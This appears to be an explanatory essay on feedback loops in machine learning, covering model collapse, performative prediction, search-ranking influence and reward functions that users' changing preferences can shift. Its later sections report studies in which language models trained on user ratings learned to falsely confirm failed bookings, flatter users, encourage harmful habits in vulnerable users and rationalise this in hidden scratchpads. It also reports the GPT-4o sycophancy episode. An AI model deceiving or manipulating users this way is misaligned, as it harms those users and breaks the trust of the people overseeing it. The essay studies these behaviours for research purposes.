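A filter can also check whether an answer is correct, as in some self-play systems for reasoning. If the filter accepts output x with probability a(x), retraining on the accepted outputs follows the same formula with a(x) in place of e^(r(x)). Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, 39% contain ordinary errors and 1% contain an error the filter can't detect. Suppose also that the filter accepts 90% of right answers, 30% of answers with ordinary errors and all answers with undetectable errors.

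| Round | Right | Ordinary errors | Undetectable errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| 5 | 97% | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| 20 | 88% | under 0.1% | 12% |
| 40 | 47% | under 0.1% | 53% |
| 60 | 10% | under 0.1% | 90% |

The model improves quickly at first and is much better after five rounds. But right answers pass the filter slightly less often than errors it can't detect, so these errors eventually outnumber the right answers. The filter's acceptance rate rises in every round, so the decline is hard to notice without another test.

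One precaution is to get the answers from outside the loop. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), the system generates new questions in each round, and a stronger labeller with verified answers supplies the solutions. All past data stay in the pool, and each round restarts from the same base model, so errors don't carry over through the model's parameters. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that remedies for collapse assume that the developer controls the loop, knows which model generated the data or has correct labels. A developer who collects unlabelled text from the web may lack all three.

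The people who choose which outputs are used for retraining may also be malicious. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) tested retraining on CIFAR-10 images, some of them maliciously selected, and found that adding a limited amount of real data didn't protect the model.

What the model shows users can also change their preferences. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, assume that users' tastes move part of the way towards the model's average output after each round. If developers train only on users' choices, the loop can settle on any single item that starts with a large enough lead in both the model's output and users' tastes. Users come to prefer that item because they see little else, so their choices no longer show that the model has lost variety.

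Wei and colleagues prove that the loop converges to a single outcome, wherever it starts, if enough of the training data is reference data, but their proof requires a very large share. If users choose the better of two items 73% of the time when the items' rewards differ by 1, the paper's sensitivity bound guarantees convergence only when less than about 0.7% of the training data comes from users' choices, even if tastes stay fixed. As with the earlier bounds on retraining, the loop may still converge when users' choices make up a much larger share.

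## Does training push a learner to change its data in its own favour?

When users come to like whatever a generative model shows them most, as in the loop that Wei and colleagues describe, one might suspect that the model has learned to shape their tastes. That suspicion combines three claims, which need different evidence:

- Influence: the deployed model changes the data.
- Incentive: training favours models that change the data in ways that improve their own score.
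- Intent: the model represents its effect on the data and chooses its outputs for the sake of that effect.

Performative prediction can represent influence and incentive, but not intent. There is influence whenever the data distribution D(θ) varies with the model parameters θ. Whether there is also an incentive depends on the training method. A candidate model can gain from its own influence if the method compares candidates on the data each one produces, but not if it compares them all on the same data. The framework can't represent intent because two models with the same outputs produce the same data and have the same performative risk, even if they work differently inside.

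In Wei and colleagues' loop, each new model influences users' tastes, but training doesn't reward it for doing so. Developers fit the model to choices that users have already made, so the fit doesn't depend on how users' tastes will change after its release.

### How much can a platform move its data?

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of a firm's influence. Let z(u) be the current data about participant u, and z_f(u) the data that would result if the firm took action f, such as deploying a different model. The firm's performative power is

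P = max over f of the average over u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

where dist is the distance between two data points. An investigator chooses the participants, actions and distance to suit the question. For a video platform's influence on its viewers, the distance could be the change in hours spent on one genre. Testing a single action already gives a lower bound on P, and the investigator doesn't need to know how the firm trains its models or what it wants to achieve.

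A firm with little performative power, P, has little to gain from steering. Hardt and colleagues prove that a model trained on data from any earlier deployment has a performative risk at most 4LP above the lowest possible, where L again limits how much the loss changes when an example moves by one unit. In the biased coin example, suppose the current forecast is even odds and θ can be anything from 0 to ½. The most extreme forecast changes the outcome of one toss in ten, so P is 0.1. With L = 1, the bound is 0.4, and the actual difference in risk is 0.011.

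Competition reduces a firm's performative power. As more equal firms with the same loss share a market, their symmetric equilibrium approaches a performatively stable model for the distribution map that a monopolist would face. If they all collude, they choose a performatively optimal model instead. In a simplified market where participants always pick the firm that offers them more, even two firms have no performative power at equilibrium, as long as neither will deploy a model that loses money.

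Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this kind of influence in web search. They built a browser extension that rearranged the results page in about 40 milliseconds, before the user saw it. For each search, it randomly left the page alone, swapped two of the top three results, hid advertisements or shopping boxes, or combined a swap with hiding. Repeating a search gave the same arrangement, so users couldn't notice a change by reloading the page. Over five months, 85 participants made 45,625 usable clicks, almost all of them on Google.

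The table shows how many clicks Google's top result lost after each change. The last four rows cover only the 3.2% of searches where Google displayed a shopping box.

| Change to the page | Clicks lost by the top result |
|---|---|
| Moved down one place | 44% |
| Moved down two places | 63% |
| Shopping box added | 23% |
| Advertisements and shopping box added | 44% |
| Moved down one place, shopping box added | 53% |
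| Moved down one place, advertisements and shopping box added | 66% |

Google's top result got 43% of clicks in first place and 24% when the extension moved it down one place. In every arrangement, the result in first place got the most clicks on average. A search engine that retrained by putting the most-clicked result first would therefore tend to keep whichever order it started with. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe all the rankings as close to performatively stable. But relevance still mattered, because Google's top result drew more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when moved there.

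The researchers recruited the participants personally, so the exact figures may not hold for other users. The experiment also measured only what people clicked during a single search, not whether rankings change what they want.

A firm can use this kind of influence even if no learner has an incentive to. The experiment's changes imitate the conduct for which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017. Google had moved rival shopping-comparison services down its results and displayed its own in prominent boxes. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues estimate that, under plausible assumptions about where a rival's traffic comes from, small changes of this kind could redirect about 30% of its visitors.

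### What brings the steering term back?

Retraining and ordinary policy gradients leave out the steering term because they treat the data as given. However, the term can return through other parts of the development process, such as how a company chooses between finished models.

Suppose a forecaster must choose between the stable forecast for the coin, 75%, and the optimal one, 83.3%. The table gives each forecast's squared loss on different data.

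| Coins used for the test | Stable forecast | Optimal forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Those that the stable forecast produces | 0.1875 | 0.1944 |
| Those that the optimal forecast produces | 0.1792 | 0.1833 |
| Each forecast's own | 0.1875 | 0.1833 |

The stable forecast scores better whenever both forecasts are tested on the same coins, but worse when each is tested on the coins that result from its own use. A company makes the second kind of comparison when it runs an A/B test that gives two models to different groups of users. If it keeps the model that scores better, it favours influence that improves a model's score, even if both models came from ordinary retraining. The test detects only influence that differs between the groups and appears before the test ends, which is why the earlier trial of self-driving cars was misleading.

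A longer horizon can also give a reinforcement learner an incentive to influence users. If each episode consists of one recommendation, any change in the user's taste affects only later episodes, and the learner gets no credit for it. When an episode covers a year of recommendations, standard algorithms credit the learner for the effect of that change on later rewards, without an extra term in the gradient.

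*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied a third route, population-based training, which trains many learners at once. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The copies include the learners' parameters, so selection acts directly on their behaviour.

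Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive for a learner to influence its data is present if doing so would improve its score. Such an incentive is revealed if the learner would come to exert that influence given enough capacity and training, and hidden if it would not. They designed two small "unit tests" to see which training methods reveal the incentive.

In the supervised test, the learner forecasts two random numbers that each average zero, so the most accurate forecast for each is zero. But if the forecast for one exceeds 0.5, the other has no variance in the next round. The exaggerated forecast adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error, but it lowers the total error over time if it removes more variance than that.

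In the reinforcement learning test, the learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting adds ½ to the current reward but subtracts 1 from the next. A learner that always cooperates earns 0 per round, and one that always defects earns −½. The discount factor is zero, so the designers want the learner to consider only the current reward and defect. If it cooperates, it has responded to the incentive to influence its future rewards.

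In both tests, gradient learners almost never responded to the hidden incentive without population-based training. With the same loss and rewards, they often responded when population-based training was added, especially with large populations and short intervals.

Selection can reward benefits that build up over an interval, which is part of the explanation. But learners also cooperated when selection happened after every round and used only the latest reward. A learner that usually cooperates has probably just cooperated, so its current reward tends to be higher and selection copies it.

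Q-learning sometimes failed without selection. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time, even with a discount factor of zero. It had tried defection mostly during periods when it was already defecting, so it associated defection with the low rewards of those periods. A learner in Newcomb's problem can undervalue two-boxing in the same way.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. A small neural network predicts which type of article each user will click and uses the prediction to choose the top article. Seeing an article makes users more interested in its topic, and users return more often if the top article interests them. Accuracy rose faster with a population of 20 recommenders, but users' interests and the mix of people using the service also changed faster.

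An accurate recommender might change its users more just because it shows them articles they like, so Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. Population-based training produced less change than ordinary training at low accuracy, but more change once accuracy exceeded about 60%. This suggests that selection rewarded the changes themselves. But the simulation made some change inevitable, so it can't show how large the effect would be on a real news site.

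### Learning from people who change

A system whose data includes users' ratings of its outputs can improve its score by changing how users rate. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process to cover this. In the extended model, a person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, determines how they evaluate each action, and the system's actions can change that state.

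In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. At first he would rate this at −100, but exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates further exposure at +100. Suppose leaving him alone earns 0. If the system maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings, each taken at the time of the action, constant exposure earns −100 over one step, 0 over two, 100 over three and 9,800 over a hundred. For any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is to expose him every time. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning have roughly this objective, because they add up users' clicks, and each click reflects the user's state at the time.

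A designer could instead judge every step by Bob's initial preferences. The system would then not show him conspiracy theories if he started out uninterested in them. But if he already believed them, it would keep showing them to him, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Another of their examples is a therapy chatbot trained on the current preferences of a client who approves of his own unhealthy thought patterns. The chatbot would encourage those patterns even if he would later have questioned them.

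No policy is best according to both versions of Bob, so the choice of which version should count can't be settled by mathematics alone. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable choice.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what language models learn from users' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, other language models gave thumbs up or down on the users' behalf, and the next version trained on those ratings. The conversations covered four situations:

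- When a booking tool failed, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to put the user off the trip.
- When users wanted support for harmful habits, such as drug use, it learned to encourage them.
- When users were unsure about trying something harmful, it learned to leave out the risks, which made them more likely to go ahead.
- When users asked about politics, it learned to agree with even extreme views.

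These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. The researchers then made most users in the therapy conversations give sensible feedback. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to identify them from their background descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them. This may have been easier than it would be in practice, since the descriptions implied that vulnerable users were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent.

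Some of these cases don't involve changing the user. In the therapy conversations, the model gives one reply and the user rates it, so the model can do well just by giving users what they already reward. In conversations where users are unsure what to do, the model's advice changes what they do, and their experience then affects how they rate the rest of the conversation. Training rewards that influence because it happens within one conversation. The simulation made the harmful choice turn out well for the user in the short term, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

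A similar but milder case occurred in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A/B tests had looked favourable, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

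The A/B tests were a poor safeguard because they also depended on what users liked. The episode is good evidence that training on ratings can reward a model for pleasing people, but it isn't evidence that the model changed what people wanted or represented its effect on their ratings.

### Is there evidence of intent?

The unit tests show that a learner can respond to an incentive without intent. In the supervised test, the model is just two numbers, its two forecasts. In the reinforcement learning test, the policy is a single number that sets the probability of defecting. Neither is large enough to hold a representation of the future. Population-based training copied the values that happened to accompany good scores.

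Language models could represent such effects, and Williams and colleagues looked for signs of this by giving their trained models a hidden scratchpad for reasoning before they replied. Some of the reasoning was consistent with deliberate manipulation. More often, the models justified whatever behaviour training had rewarded. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suggest that such training may make a model's written reasoning a less reliable explanation of its behaviour. If so, the scratchpad alone can't prove whether a model intended to manipulate.

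The model's selective encouragement of vulnerable users is also ambiguous. It must have distinguished those users from others, but it could have learned "encourage people described like this" without representing why that earned a thumbs up. Researchers could test this by telling the model that ratings no longer affect its training or its score. A model that chose its replies to get good ratings might then change its behaviour at once, whereas a learned habit would probably persist until further training removed it.

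Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse when an agent would benefit from influencing the source of its reward. They define an instrumental goal as an event that the agent can cause and that increases its observed reward. They use diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. If no chain of arrows runs from the agent's actions through the user's opinions to the reward, changing those opinions can't be an instrumental goal, however capable the agent is. If there is such a chain, changing them may or may not be an instrumental goal, because the diagram doesn't show how strong each effect is or whether it is positive or negative.

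An instrumental goal in this sense is a fact about what would earn reward, so it is closer to an incentive than to an intention. Everitt and colleagues leave open whether an agent would need advanced causal reasoning to act on such a goal. They also mention, as an unproven hypothesis, that social media algorithms already influence users' emotions to get more "likes".

### What would the remedies cost?

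Most remedies for unwanted steering target the incentive, since removing it doesn't require knowing whether the model has any intent. The simplest is a short horizon. With a horizon of one step, a system that maximizes Bob's ratings doesn't steer him. But a short horizon also removes the reward for helping people in ways they appreciate only later, and Carroll and colleagues warn that it can create other incentives for influence. It can also miss problems like the false booking confirmation, which earns a good rating immediately. A longer horizon could include the customer's reaction on finding that there is no ticket.

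A short horizon also has to apply to the whole training process. In the unit tests, a discount factor of zero didn't stop population-based training from rewarding influence. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another learner benefited from its influence. This "context swapping" reduced the behaviour to near its normal level in most versions of both tests, but it didn't work in the news simulation. It also requires several separate environments, and users who talk to one another would not be separate.

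Designers can also penalize changes in users, but over a hundred steps a one-off penalty would have to exceed 9,800 to stop the system from converting Bob. They also need to estimate how users would have changed anyway. Penalizing every change also gives the system an incentive to keep people's preferences as they are. Krueger and colleagues point out that people should remain free to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence. They prefer to remove the incentive to change people without adding an incentive to keep them the same.

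A designer can remove the incentive to change the user by leaving out of the objective any reward that comes from having changed them. The system is then rewarded according to the rating the user would have given without its influence. In the diagrams of Everitt and colleagues, this removes the path from the action through the user's opinions to the reward. Nobody observes that rating, so the designer has to estimate it from a causal model of the user, and errors in the model can bring the incentive back. The system may also still influence people by accident, and the objective doesn't discourage this.

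Such an objective also removes influence that people want. A hospital uses a readmission model to prevent readmissions, and a collision warning is useful because drivers react to it. Fybish and Susnjak describe a similar disagreement between those who think influence on outcomes may be beneficial and those who want to counteract it. They cite the philosopher Donal Khosrowi, who finds both positions unsatisfactory because welcoming influence may let values undermine a model's credibility, while counteracting it may lose real benefits.

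Another option is to change the feedback. Williams and colleagues mixed safety examples into the training data, which reduced harmful behaviour only a little but improved the models' scores on standard safety tests. Using another language model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Any filter that misses some kinds of manipulation carries this risk, because training can still reward the kinds it misses.
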